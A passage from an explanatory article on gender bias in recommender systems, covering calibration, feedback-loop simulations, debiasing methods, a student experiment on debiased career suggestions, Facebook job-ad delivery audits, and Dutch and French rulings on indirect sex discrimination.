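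If caring professions make up 30% of the catalogue, the ratio is 60/30 = 2 for the girls' history and 75/30 = 2.5 for their recommendations, so the bias disparity is 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25. The catalogue share cancels out, so 75/60 − 1 gives the same answer. A value of zero means that the system reproduces the group's skew, whatever caused it.

Tsintzou and colleagues applied the measure to action and romance films, using MovieLens ratings from 981 men and 278 women. Their recommender matched similar users, much as in the toy example of students. The table gives romance's approximate share of the two genres, converted from their results.

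| Users | Romance in history | Romance in recommendations | Bias disparity for romance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 29% | 14% | −0.51 |
| Women | 51% | 42% | −0.17 |

The recommender that Tsintzou and colleagues tested amplified men's preference for action. It recommended more action than romance to women, even though they slightly preferred romance. This also happened when the team used equal numbers of women and men, so the men's greater numbers don't explain it. The team attributes it to the men's stronger preference. In their tests with artificial data, recommendations for a group with no preference also reflected the preference of a group that had one. Mansoury and Burke also note in *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation* (2019) that an algorithm can amplify a group's bias or reverse it.

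### Calibration

Calibration keeps bias disparity near zero. The Netflix researcher Harald Steck introduced the term in 2018. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach quote his example in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), in which a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get about 70% romance and 30% action. A system that fills each slot with the film she is most likely to enjoy may show her only romance, because she is more likely to enjoy a romance each time.

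*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that calibration can be the most useful choice for the user, even though it seems to sacrifice accuracy. Suppose she will watch one film tonight, and there is a 70% chance that she wants romance and a 30% chance that she wants action. The list is only as useful to her as its best film in the genre she wants. If the appeal of films follows an exponential distribution, adding an *n*th film of a genre raises the expected appeal of the best one by an amount proportional to 1/*n*. The *n*th romance film is then worth 0.7/*n* and the *n*th action film 0.3/*n*. The seventh romance film and the third action film are each worth 0.1, while an eighth romance film would add only 0.0875. The best list of ten therefore has seven romance films and three action films, as calibration requires.

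Most systems calibrate by re-ranking. The recommender first produces a list of candidates, usually 100, and a second step chooses the final list $L$ that maximises

$$(1 - \lambda) \times \text{relevance}(L) - \lambda \times D(P, Q), \qquad D(P, Q) = \sum_g P(g) \ln \frac{P(g)}{Q(g)}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the share of category $g$ in the user's history and $Q(g)$ is its share of the list. The distance $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical and 0.054 for a 60/40 history and a 75/25 list. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much relevance the designers will give up for a closer match.

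If every user's list matches her history, the group's bias disparity will be close to zero, but a low bias disparity doesn't guarantee that individual lists are calibrated. A system could show half the girls only caring professions and the other half only technical ones, and still match the group's average. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) similarly found in simulated music recommendations that models that preserved the average proportions of US and local music did not necessarily give users calibrated lists.

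Calibration also preserves any skew in a user's history. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that it may maintain an existing bias on job platforms. They add that calibration can reduce variety for a user with only one past interest, and that old preferences may no longer apply.

### A feedback loop in numbers

An invented model shows how a skew can grow. Let $p$ be the share of caring professions among the career videos that girls have watched, and suppose that the recommender gives extra weight to whichever category is in the majority:

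$$r = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

When caring professions make up 60% of the girls' history, the recommended share $r$ is 69%. Half of what the girls watch next comes from the recommendations. They choose the other half themselves, in the same proportions as their history, so caring professions make up 65% of what they watch. The system then retrains on the new figure.

| Round | History | Recommended | Watched next |
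|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 77% | 71% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% | 78% |

If boys start at 40%, their share falls to 35% and then 29%. After two rounds, the gap between girls and boys grows from 20 percentage points to about 42. Calibrated recommendations would keep girls at 60% and boys at 40% indefinitely.

The model assumes that the girls' own choices change along with their history. If they instead kept picking caring professions 60% of the time whenever they chose for themselves, the share would still rise to 65% and 68% in the first two rounds. It would eventually level off at 75%, the average of 60% in the half they choose themselves and 90% in the half recommended to them. The early figures are almost the same whether the girls' tastes change or stay fixed, so researchers have to look at what girls choose when nothing is recommended to them to distinguish the two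 cases.

The result also depends on the recommender. Tsintzou and colleagues simulated five rounds of recommendations for two groups of equal size and opposite preferences. When about 60% of a group's choices were in its preferred category, that share hardly changed. Smaller shares shrank towards an even split, and larger ones grew. When the researchers re-ranked the recommendations to match each group's existing preferences, shares up to 65% stayed roughly constant. Larger ones still grew a little, because the simulated users were less likely to accept the items that re-ranking had added.

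### When women's and men's profiles converge

The feedback loop doesn't always widen the gap between women's and men's tastes. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations with MovieLens data from 4,331 men and 1,709 women. In each round, users picked films from their lists, favouring those near the top, and the system added the picks to their profiles and retrained. The team tested three algorithms, one of which recommended the most popular films to everyone.

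With all three, women's and men's mixes of genres became much more similar. Women's profiles moved towards the whole population's initial mix, which mostly reflected men's tastes because men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings. Women's profiles also ended up further from where they started than men's did.

This and the results of Tsintzou and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop tends to favour large groups and strong preferences. Career recommendations on a site used mostly by men might push girls towards technical work, and those on a site used mostly by women might push boys towards caring work. Either result could weaken a stereotype, but by accident, and the site would serve the smaller group badly. Mansoury and colleagues caution that their simulation shows changes in the profiles the system stores, not in users' intrinsic preferences.

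### Women and men as authors

Another gendered pattern is whether people read books by women or by men. Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, found that women had written 23% of the Library of Congress books whose author's gender they could identify. On the reading site GoodReads, women had written 38% of such books, but these accounted for 48% of the times users rated a book or added one to their shelves, so readers there chose women's books more often than they would have by picking at random from the site.

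The researchers then took 1,000 users from each site and generated 50 recommendations for each user with four common algorithms. The table gives the average share of books by women.

| | Amazon | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own books | 39.4% | 44.8% |
| Matching similar readers | 40.1% | 42.2% |
| Matching similar books | 36.5% | 49.1% |
| Embeddings (ALS method) | 39.8% | 43.7% |
| Embeddings (BPR method) | 38.3% | 44.6% |

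Most of the averages are close to what users already read, with deviations in both directions. Users who read more books by women were also recommended more of them. When the algorithms learned from star ratings instead of which books people had chosen, they recommended a larger share of books by men. On GoodReads, the algorithm that matches similar readers then recommended 36.4% books by women, compared with 45.3% in the users' own ratings.

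Designers could change the balance with little loss of accuracy. With the GoodReads data on chosen books, recommending books by women and men equally reduced accuracy by about 2% to 7%, depending on the algorithm. Matching each reader's own balance of female and male authors reduced it by at most about 4%. These results describe a single round of recommendations, and the researchers could identify the author's gender for only about 35% of GoodReads books.

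Saxena and Jain (2021), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Recommender Systems with Explicit Feedback*, tried to respect each reader's leanings without passing them on to others. They estimated a reader's bias from the ratio between her average ratings of books by men and by women, and raised her ratings of books by women to remove it. They trained the recommender on the corrected ratings, then put each reader's leaning back into her own recommendations only. On Amazon data, this reduced the measured bias by 27% to 42% but increased prediction errors by 8% to 12%. The method treats any difference between a reader's average ratings as bias, although she may have read better books by men.

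### Music and the order of the list

A music recommender can include women in proportion to users' past listening and still give them much less exposure, because it ranks them lower and listeners pay most attention to the top of the list. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) examined a common algorithm with data from about 112,000 Last.fm users. Women made up 25.26% of the solo artists in users' listening and 25.44% of the artists recommended, a bias disparity of less than 0.01. But on average, the first woman appeared around eighth place in the list, while the first man appeared between first and second.

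The team also interviewed nine artists, seven of them men. The artists mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all of them wanted platforms to promote women's music. Some recommended a gradual change so that listeners wouldn't react against it.

Ferraro and colleagues tested this idea by moving every male artist down a fixed number of places and simulating 20 rounds of listening. A penalty of seven places raised women's share of recommendations by almost 2 percentage points and reduced ranking accuracy by 4.9%. A penalty of 20 places raised the share by more than 6 points but reduced accuracy by 15%. Over time, the system needed to move fewer artists because its ordinary recommendations included more women. The simulation assumed that listeners played all of the top ten artists recommended to them, so it couldn't show whether real listeners would accept the new rankings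 or change their habits.

*It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) varied that assumption. Some simulated listeners played everything, some played half the list at random, some gave up partway through, and some were 10% more likely to play men. These differences affected women's exposure much less than the choice of re-ranking method. Exposure also changed little over five rounds, even without re-ranking, so the skew towards men persisted but did not grow substantially. Listeners with a stronger bias might have produced a different result.

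### The diversity paradox

Earlier studies suggested that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but more like everyone else's, a pattern known as the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tested this with a more realistic simulation, based on the histories of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 Last.fm listeners. It covered two simulated years and retrained eight recommenders every month. For each choice, users followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose for themselves.

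The team measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a user consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 if they consume one of them almost exclusively. Individual variety fell steadily over time at every adoption rate, a decline that a comparison made only at the end of the two years would have missed. At that point, Last.fm listeners who followed more recommendations had more varied habits than those who followed fewer, which seems to support the first half of the paradox. The effect on Amazon was slight.

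The adoption rates ran from 0 to 1, and at 0 nobody follows recommendations, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered were the ones they had already consumed most, and another 40% were the most popular items overall. Such users may narrow their habits even without recommendations.

The effects across users depended on the platform and the algorithm. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient for Amazon's total sales rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. With three of the eight algorithms, the overlap between Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled, whereas on Last.fm the overlap rose by at most about 15%. Barlacchi and colleagues did not compare women with men. Their results give some reason to expect a girl's feed to narrow over time, but not to expect it to narrow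 towards what other girls like.

### Whether people's own tastes change

All these simulations need a rule for how users respond to recommendations, so they can't show how real people's preferences develop. A platform's logs are more informative if they separate what users chose unprompted from what the platform suggested.

*Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, by Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, examined 30 days of Spotify streams from 2020. Women artists and mixed groups accounted for 21.75% of the streams that listeners found for themselves and 23.55% of those from playlists compiled by editors or algorithms. Spotify's recommendations therefore leaned slightly less towards men than listeners' own choices did.

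The researchers then studied 200,000 US subscribers over 28 days in 2018. Listeners who heard more women artists through recommendations also played more of them unprompted, and the link was stronger for male listeners. But Spotify recommends more women artists to people who already like them, so the link would exist even if recommendations changed nobody's taste. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer describe this study as showing that recommending more women artists increased unprompted listening to them, but a correlation can't establish that. The Spotify team also found no significant difference between female and male listeners in how much they played women artists, so both groups shared the preference for men's music.

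David Holtz and colleagues reported an experiment in 2020 in which about 900,000 Spotify users saw podcast recommendations. Some users got recommendations based on their own music listening, and the rest got podcasts popular in their demographic group. The personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 29% but made each person's podcasts about 12% less varied. They also affected what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment didn't change. Because this was an experiment, it is good evidence that recommendations can influence later choices, though a listener who returns to a podcast may only have found one that suits a taste she already had.

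Smaller studies show that people often accept an altered list without noticing. In their survey, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe an experiment with 500 participants in which calibration led people to choose less popular, lower-budget films without lowering their opinion of the recommendations. Participants noticed the change in fairness only when the system explained it. In the only live test of calibration they found, a platform promoted less popular items without losing clicks. Tests like these usually last a few weeks, so they provide little evidence about long-term tastes, and these two concerned popularity rather than gender.

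Some beliefs seem to persist even when people see different content. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, who replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. Users saw considerably different content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. A teenager's ideas about careers may be less settled than an adult's politics, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on the girl with the career videos.

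An experiment outside recommender research is closer to her case. Thomas Breda and colleagues had women scientists visit randomly chosen French high school classes for an hour. The visits made high-achieving girls in their final year more likely to enrol in selective, male-dominated science courses, but had no detectable effect on the course choices of students two years younger. Even brief exposure can therefore change a gendered career choice, at least for girls who are well prepared and about to decide. A recommended video would probably make a weaker impression than a scientist who answers questions in a classroom.

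On video platforms, researchers have mostly used test accounts. For *Recommending Toxicity* (2024), a team at Dublin City University set up TikTok and YouTube Shorts accounts that posed as teenage boys. All of them received anti-feminist or other extremist content within 23 minutes, whether or not they had looked for it. After 400 videos, about three-quarters of the recommendations were toxic, mostly videos promoting male dominance or attacking feminism. The accounts had watched such videos when they appeared, so the result shows how quickly a feed can follow apparent interest, but not whether a girl's account with the same viewing history would have received the same videos.

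Test accounts also can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes, because they have none. To test whether a feed changes girls' interests, a platform could randomly assign teenagers to receive either calibrated career videos or its usual recommendations for a year, then compare what girls and boys in each group search for on their own. The teenagers and their parents would have to consent, and the company would have to be willing to publish the results.

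## What happens when gender is removed from recommendations

If a recommender narrows a girl's feed because of her gender, an obvious remedy is to stop it from using her gender. Engineers have several debiasing methods for this, which differ in what else they remove. In the invented audit of Ben, Anna and Clara, gender itself accounted for 6 percentage points of the gap in engineering suggestions, and different interests accounted for the other 24. Some methods aim to remove only the 6 points due to gender, while others also remove some or all of the 24 due to interests.

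### Leaving gender out

The simplest method is to delete gender from the data. If Anna's and Ben's records are otherwise identical, they will then get the same suggestions. But real records differ in other ways. Suppose Anna listens to a podcast whose audience is mostly women, few of whom chose engineering. The system may learn to suggest engineering to her less often, even though her taste in podcasts has no bearing on whether she would enjoy it.

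Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation*, measured the effect of removing gender from a podcast recommender at Spotify. They trained it with and without users' gender, then had a simple classifier guess each user's gender from the numbers the recommender had learned about that person. The classifier was right 99% of the time when the training data included gender and about 82% when it didn't. When the classifier instead guessed from the podcasts a user had played, removing gender lowered its accuracy only from 83.2% to 82.9%.

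Removing gender weakened some associations. The link between sports podcasts and male users fell by 22%, and the link between true crime and female users by 19%. When the classifier predicted gender from the podcasts users played, it also mistook fewer women for men (11.3% instead of 17.9%) but more men for women (23.7% instead of 15.7%).

Film ratings can also reveal a user's gender. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, cite earlier work that inferred it with 80% accuracy. They surveyed 630 people to establish which genres are stereotypically male or female, and found that algorithms predicted gender more accurately from ratings combined with these stereotypes than from ratings alone.

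### Subtracting a gender direction

Another method changes how the system represents each user's tastes. The career recommender that learned from Facebook likes had a gender direction, which ran from the average man's embedding to the average woman's. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023), explain how they removed it:

$$p' = p - (p \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $p$ is the user's embedding and $v$ is the gender direction, scaled to length one. The product $p \cdot v$ measures how far $p$ extends along $v$, and the formula subtracts that part of $p$.

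Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for caring work and one for dance. A user has $p = (2, 1)$, and the gender direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ because women in the data score higher on both. Then $p \cdot v = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, and

$$p' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

Her recorded liking for caring work falls by more than half, and her mild liking for dance becomes a mild dislike. The numbers in a real embedding aren't labeled this clearly, but the subtraction can erase real interests in the same way.

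The formula doesn't use the user's own gender, so a man with the same likes would lose just as much. Before the subtraction, he would have received the same suggestions as her, because the embeddings contained only likes. The subtraction therefore acts on the effect gender has through preferences. It makes the average embeddings of women and men identical, though the groups can still differ, for instance if one group's tastes are more varied.

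### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training can remove more complicated patterns. Engineers add a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess each user's gender from the embedding. They then train the recommender to predict what users like while making the adversary fail. *FedAU2* (2025) states the goal in a form that simplifies to

$$\min_{\Theta} \max_{\omega} \; L_{rec} - \lambda L_{adv}$$

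$L_{rec}$ is the recommender's error in predicting likes, and $L_{adv}$ is the adversary's error in guessing gender. The adversary adjusts its settings $\omega$ to reduce $L_{adv}$, while the recommender adjusts its settings $\Theta$ to reduce $L_{rec}$ and increase $L_{adv}$. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy in predicting likes the recommender gives up to hide gender.

Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026) prove in *Post-Training Fairness Control* that this also limits the gap between women's and men's average predicted scores. If women's scores for nursing were much higher than men's on average, an adversary could guess gender from the scores alone. So if even the best possible adversary fails, the averages must be close. A real adversary may be less capable and miss a difference. *RAID* (2025) describes a related training method for protecting privacy. After this training, a classifier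 could guess users' gender no better than chance.

Adversarial training treats Anna's podcast and Clara's interest in caring work the same way. If either helps the adversary predict gender, the recommender learns to hide it. The method can therefore remove the direct effect of gender and much of its effect through preferences, and it moves the system towards demographic parity.

### Reordering the finished list

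Re-ranking changes the list a recommender produces without changing the recommender itself. Its effect depends on the mix of subjects designers aim for. If they match each list to the user's own history, as in calibration, Clara will still see less engineering than Ben. If they give everyone the same mix, that difference disappears.

Users can sometimes re-rank recommendations without the company's help, because re-ranking needs only the system's output. In *Overhead-free User-side Recommender Systems* (2024), researchers without special access to the social network X reordered its suggestions of accounts to follow. In their single example, Tom Hanks's account, X suggested only men, while the reordered list had equal numbers of women and men. This balanced the gender of the people recommended but did not change how X treats female and male users.

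### The cost in accuracy

Hiding information about users usually makes predictions worse, but how much worse varies widely. The table compares results from three studies that measured unfairness differently. Zhu and colleagues, who used data modelled on LinkedIn's job adverts, measured how often the system recommended jobs that people had dismissed. The other two studies measured a gap between women's and men's recommendations or predicted scores.

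| Change to the system | Study | Unfairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out age, gender and education | Zhu and colleagues | −2% | −19% |
| Adversarial training on all three | Zhu and colleagues | −18% | −23% |
| Adversarial training, from the loosest to the strictest of five settings | Chen and colleagues | −30% | −5% |
| Subtracting the gender direction and training on both genders | Wang and colleagues | −18% | +39% |

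Leaving out the attributes was a poor trade-off in the job data, because it caused most of the accuracy loss that adversarial training did but barely reduced the dismissed adverts. Much of that loss may have come from removing education, which is highly relevant to job fit, so the figures don't show how much accuracy would fall if only gender were removed.

Chen and colleagues used film data that isolate gender. Moving from the loosest setting to the fourth reduced the gap by 25% and accuracy by only 1.4%. The last step reduced the remaining gap by 6% and accuracy by another 3.7%. Even the loosest setting included some debiasing, so these figures show how much accuracy is lost when debiasing becomes stricter, not the total loss compared with no debiasing.

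The debiased career recommender's gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The gender-aware system used separate models for women and men, so each model had less training data. Both systems were also very inaccurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the top three suggestions scored 0.0016 for the gender-aware system and 0.0024 for the debiased one. If each user had declared one of the 1,380 majors, listing the majors in random order would score about 0.0015.

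The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. When Saxena and Jain corrected readers' ratings of books by women, prediction errors rose by 11% to 18% on data from Book-Crossing, another book site, and by less on data from Amazon.

All these tests count a recommendation as correct if it matches what users did. If a woman avoided engineering because she had heard that maths is for boys, a system that suggests engineering to her loses accuracy even if she would have loved it. People who want systems to serve existing preferences can treat this loss of accuracy as a harm to users, but those who want systems to resist stereotypes have reason to think that some of it does users no harm.

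### An experiment with 202 students

Wang and colleagues asked 202 students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, what they thought of debiased recommendations. They posted the study in 2021, then published it as *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* (2022) and in a 2023 journal article. All three versions concern the same students, so they count as one experiment.

Each student rated 48 well-known items that represented topics in the Facebook data, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. The system then suggested three majors. Students said whether they would consider each one as a future career, and whether they thought women or men dominated the field. A "yes" scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0.5 and "no" scored 0.

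The researchers randomly assigned female and male students to a gender-aware or a debiased system. Five students who identified as non-binary or withheld their gender all used the debiased system. The gender-aware system based its suggestions on the choices of people of the student's gender, while the debiased system learned from both genders and subtracted the gender direction. The gender-aware system suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. In the debiased system, computer science made up 4.8% of men's suggestions and 4.1% of women's.

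The average acceptance score was 0.372 for the gender-aware system and 0.279 for the debiased one. The difference is statistically significant and equivalent to about nine more students in every hundred saying "yes" instead of "no" to a suggestion. Students were also slightly keener to use the gender-aware system again (3.47 out of 5, compared with 3.20), though that difference could be due to chance.

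Acceptance also varied with who students thought dominated the field.

| Perceived dominant gender | Average acceptance |
|---|---|
| The student's own | 0.364 |
| Unclear | 0.342 |
| The other | 0.23 |

Men accounted for most of this pattern. They scored 0.467 for fields they thought men dominated and 0.145 for fields they thought women dominated. Women accepted both kinds about equally.

### What the result can support

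The experiment is good evidence that these students preferred the gender-aware system to the debiased one, but much weaker evidence that they objected to losing gendered advice. The gender-aware system used different models for women and men, so gender affected its recommendations both directly and through preferences. The debiased system removed the direct effect and part of the effect through preferences at the same time. Students might have been happy with a system that removed only the direct effect, treating Anna like Ben and leaving Clara's interests alone, but the experiment didn't include one.

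The debiased system also dropped a term that favoured common majors. Students may be less willing to consider a subject they have barely heard of, whichever gender tends to choose it. The gender-aware system's offline accuracy was close to that of random ordering, so its higher acceptance was probably not due to accurate predictions of what each student liked.

Students' reluctance to enter fields dominated by the other gender explains little of the gap in acceptance between the two systems. Such fields made up 25% of the debiased system's suggestions and 15% of the gender-aware system's. Average acceptance was 0.23 for these fields and 0.364 for fields dominated by the student's own gender. If each of the extra 10 suggestions per hundred replaced one from a field dominated by the student's own gender, average acceptance would fall by 0.10 × (0.364 − 0.23), or about 0.013. The actual gap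 was 0.093, so roughly six-sevenths of it must come from something else.

Almost half of the participants were final-year undergraduates or graduate students, so many had probably settled on a subject already. A seventeen-year-old who hasn't yet applied to university might react differently.

A lower average score also doesn't mean that debiasing failed. The gender-aware system never suggested computer science to women, so no woman could accept it. A debiased system can have more of its suggestions rejected and still lead more women to consider the subject.

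### Three explanations for the preference

**Students may know what suits them.** Women and men differ in their interests on average, so other women's choices may guide a woman better than everyone's choices. A man who has no interest in nursing will turn it down regardless of who works in it. On this reading, the debiased system made worse recommendations, and people who think systems should serve users' preferences would not want it. But the study recorded only whether students would consider a subject, not whether they would have enjoyed it.

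**Students may share the stereotypes.** Wang and colleagues favour this explanation. Only 5.5% of students disagreed that gender stereotypes in career choice are undesirable, and only 2% agreed that they would avoid a field dominated by the other gender. But people tend to understate views they think others will disapprove of, so the researchers also asked about each field separately. Students who said they didn't mind entering a field dominated by the other gender accepted fields dominated by either gender about equally, while the rest preferred fields dominated by their own. This supports the explanation, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and was not clear among users of the debiased system alone.

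**Students may foresee discrimination.** Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased person might avoid a field where they expect others to hold them back. That choice would be a sensible response to the field, not a sign that they misjudge their own abilities. The women in this study didn't avoid male-dominated fields, but they may still have expected unfair treatment. The researchers suggest that high pay and status attract women to these fields, and these could outweigh that expectation. Men considering nursing may expect lower pay and nothing to make up for it.

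The explanations call for different responses. If students know what suits them, designers should not change the suggestions. Better information might help students who believe a stereotype, but students who foresee discrimination need departments and employers to change.

An experiment could help show whether students avoid a subject because of the subject itself, the gender mix of its students, or fear of discrimination. Researchers could suggest the same subject to similar students but tell them different things about the department, such as the share of women in it and how well it treats women. If women became more willing to study engineering after learning that a department treats women well, fear of discrimination was probably holding them back. If men lost interest in a subject after learning that most of its students were women, their loss of interest can't be entirely due to the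 subject itself.

### Explaining debiased suggestions

Wang and colleagues also asked their participants what would make them more likely to accept debiased suggestions. Twenty replied and rated each idea from 1 to 5.

| What the system could do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain fairness and bias in the system | 4.20 |
| Suggest the subject as a minor or alongside the current major | 4.10 |
| Describe the personal benefits, such as income | 3.85 |
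| Describe the benefits to society | 3.50 |
| Tell success stories of people of the student's gender | 3.30 |
| Show that the gender imbalance is smaller than the student assumed | 3.25 |

The most popular explanation, which scored 4.4, described how biased data lead a system to suggest computer science more often to men. A side-by-side comparison of the two systems' suggestions scored lowest, at 3.9. One student objected to any mention of who dominates a field, saying, "I only want to know what matches my interests." The student also thought that success stories make people in a minority look like exceptions.

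These ratings are predictions by a small group who chose to reply. Nobody in the survey received a recommendation with an explanation and then decided whether to accept it. People often misjudge what will influence them. Respondents rated success stories near the bottom, yet the women scientists who visited French schools did influence some girls' choice of courses.

Whether or not explanations raise acceptance, they also reveal changes that users would otherwise miss, as people did in the film experiment on calibration. Missing a change to a list of films matters little, but a designer who quietly changed which degrees a system suggests would be making a much more serious decision for the user.

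### Letting users choose

*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) proposes letting each user select the attributes that shouldn't influence their recommendations, so users who disagree about debiasing don't all need the same system. A student could ask for advice about degrees that doesn't depend on her gender, while her sister lets the system use hers.

Chen and colleagues' method would also let people choose how strict the debiasing should be. They train the recommender once, with a small extra module for each of the five settings, and can then switch between settings. Earlier methods needed separate training for each. The researchers mainly describe this as a choice for the people who run or oversee the system, but a platform could also offer it to its users.

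A student who asks a system to ignore her gender would need to know what it will do. It could delete the gender she entered, which leaves most of the proxies in place, or hide everything that predicts her gender, which may include her liking for caring work. If she wants the same advice as a man with her interests, the second option would remove too much. If she wants to see what she might have liked with a different upbringing, even the second option can only move her suggestions closer to the average for everyone.

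## Job adverts: delivery audits and legal rulings

Equality law may decide whether gender can influence which job adverts people see, whatever designers or users want. In 2025 the equality bodies of the Netherlands and France each found that Facebook had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex by showing some job adverts mostly to men and others mostly to women. Meta, which owns Facebook, has said that it tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most. People who think systems should serve existing preferences could defend this practice in the same way.

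### How an advert finds its audience

An employer who advertises on Facebook writes the advert, sets a budget and chooses who may see it, which can be every adult in the country. The employer also picks an objective, such as getting as many clicks as possible. Facebook then decides who actually sees the advert. Whenever a user's feed has room for one, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's value in the auction:

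$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Meta usually sets the bids too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose an airline advertises for pilots. It bids 100 cents for a click, and its quality score is worth 0.5 cents. The invented figures in the table show two ways only men could end up seeing the advert.

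| Situation | Pilot advert, male user | Best rival, male user | Pilot advert, female user | Best rival, female user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men are likelier to click (2% against 1%) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Rivals pay more to reach women | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

In the first situation, women are half as likely as men to click, but they never see the advert. In the second, women are just as interested as men, but richer advertisers outbid the airline for them. Real auctions have many different rivals, so an advert rarely goes only to men.

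Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker showed in 2019 that the price of reaching women can affect who sees a job advert. They ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, with targeting meant to be gender-neutral, and Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. Women who saw the advert were at least as likely to click on it, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the gap. Young women are expensive to reach because so many advertisers want to show them adverts.

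In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect when they changed only the budget. Men made up over 55% of the audience for adverts with very low budgets and under 45% for adverts with high budgets. None of the three positions on stereotyped preferences would justify a gap that arises this way, because it has nothing to do with what women want.

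### Audits of job adverts

Ali and colleagues also tested whether an advert's content affects who sees it. They ran adverts for eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, targeted at the same audience at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. All the adverts faced the same competition, so differences in who saw them had to come from how Facebook handled their content. The audience reached was over 90% male for lumber jobs and 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs.

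Facebook probably classified the pictures in adverts automatically and predicted who would like them, rather than learning from the reactions of the first people to see each advert. The researchers tested this by making pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for adverts with hidden pictures of stereotypically masculine subjects, and about 45% for those with feminine subjects. Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions can't explain the difference. The test doesn't show whether the prediction used people's gender or their past behaviour.

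A platform could still argue that it showed lumber jobs to men because more men were qualified for them. US law lets employers select on qualifications that a job really requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), using pairs of jobs that need the same skills at companies with different shares of men and women. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The researchers ran both adverts at the same time for the same audience, built from North Carolina voter records with roughly equal numbers of women and men.

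On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a larger share of men than the Instacart advert did. On LinkedIn, the researchers found no significant difference. The audit rules out qualifications as a defence of the gap on Facebook, but it doesn't rule out interest. Women may be more willing to deliver groceries than pizza, in which case Facebook could have predicted a real preference.

The campaign group Global Witness ran simpler tests with real vacancies, starting in the UK in 2021. It repeated them in six countries for *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), opening the adverts to all adults and using an objective that favoured people likely to click. The table includes figures from the later tests, as reported by Ekklesia, a British news site.

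| Where | Job | Who saw the advert |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Six countries, 2023 | Mechanic | 91% men |
| Six countries, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 79% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |

These tests had fewer controls than the academic audits. But if the higher price of reaching women alone explained the results, adverts for nursery nurses would also have gone mostly to men.

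### The Dutch and French rulings

Global Witness took its results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. In France, it worked with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, which complained to the Défenseur des droits, the public body responsible for fighting discrimination.

Under EU law, a practice discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once complainants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to show that there was none. This rule is important here because only Meta can see the data and the model behind its predictions.

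The Dutch Institute ruled on 18 February 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute treated showing job adverts as a service under Dutch equality law, so Meta had its own duty not to discriminate, whatever the employers had asked for. The Institute accepted that Global Witness's research created a presumption of indirect discrimination, and found that Meta hadn't refuted it. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* adds that Meta acknowledged its algorithm could use gender data, and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping.

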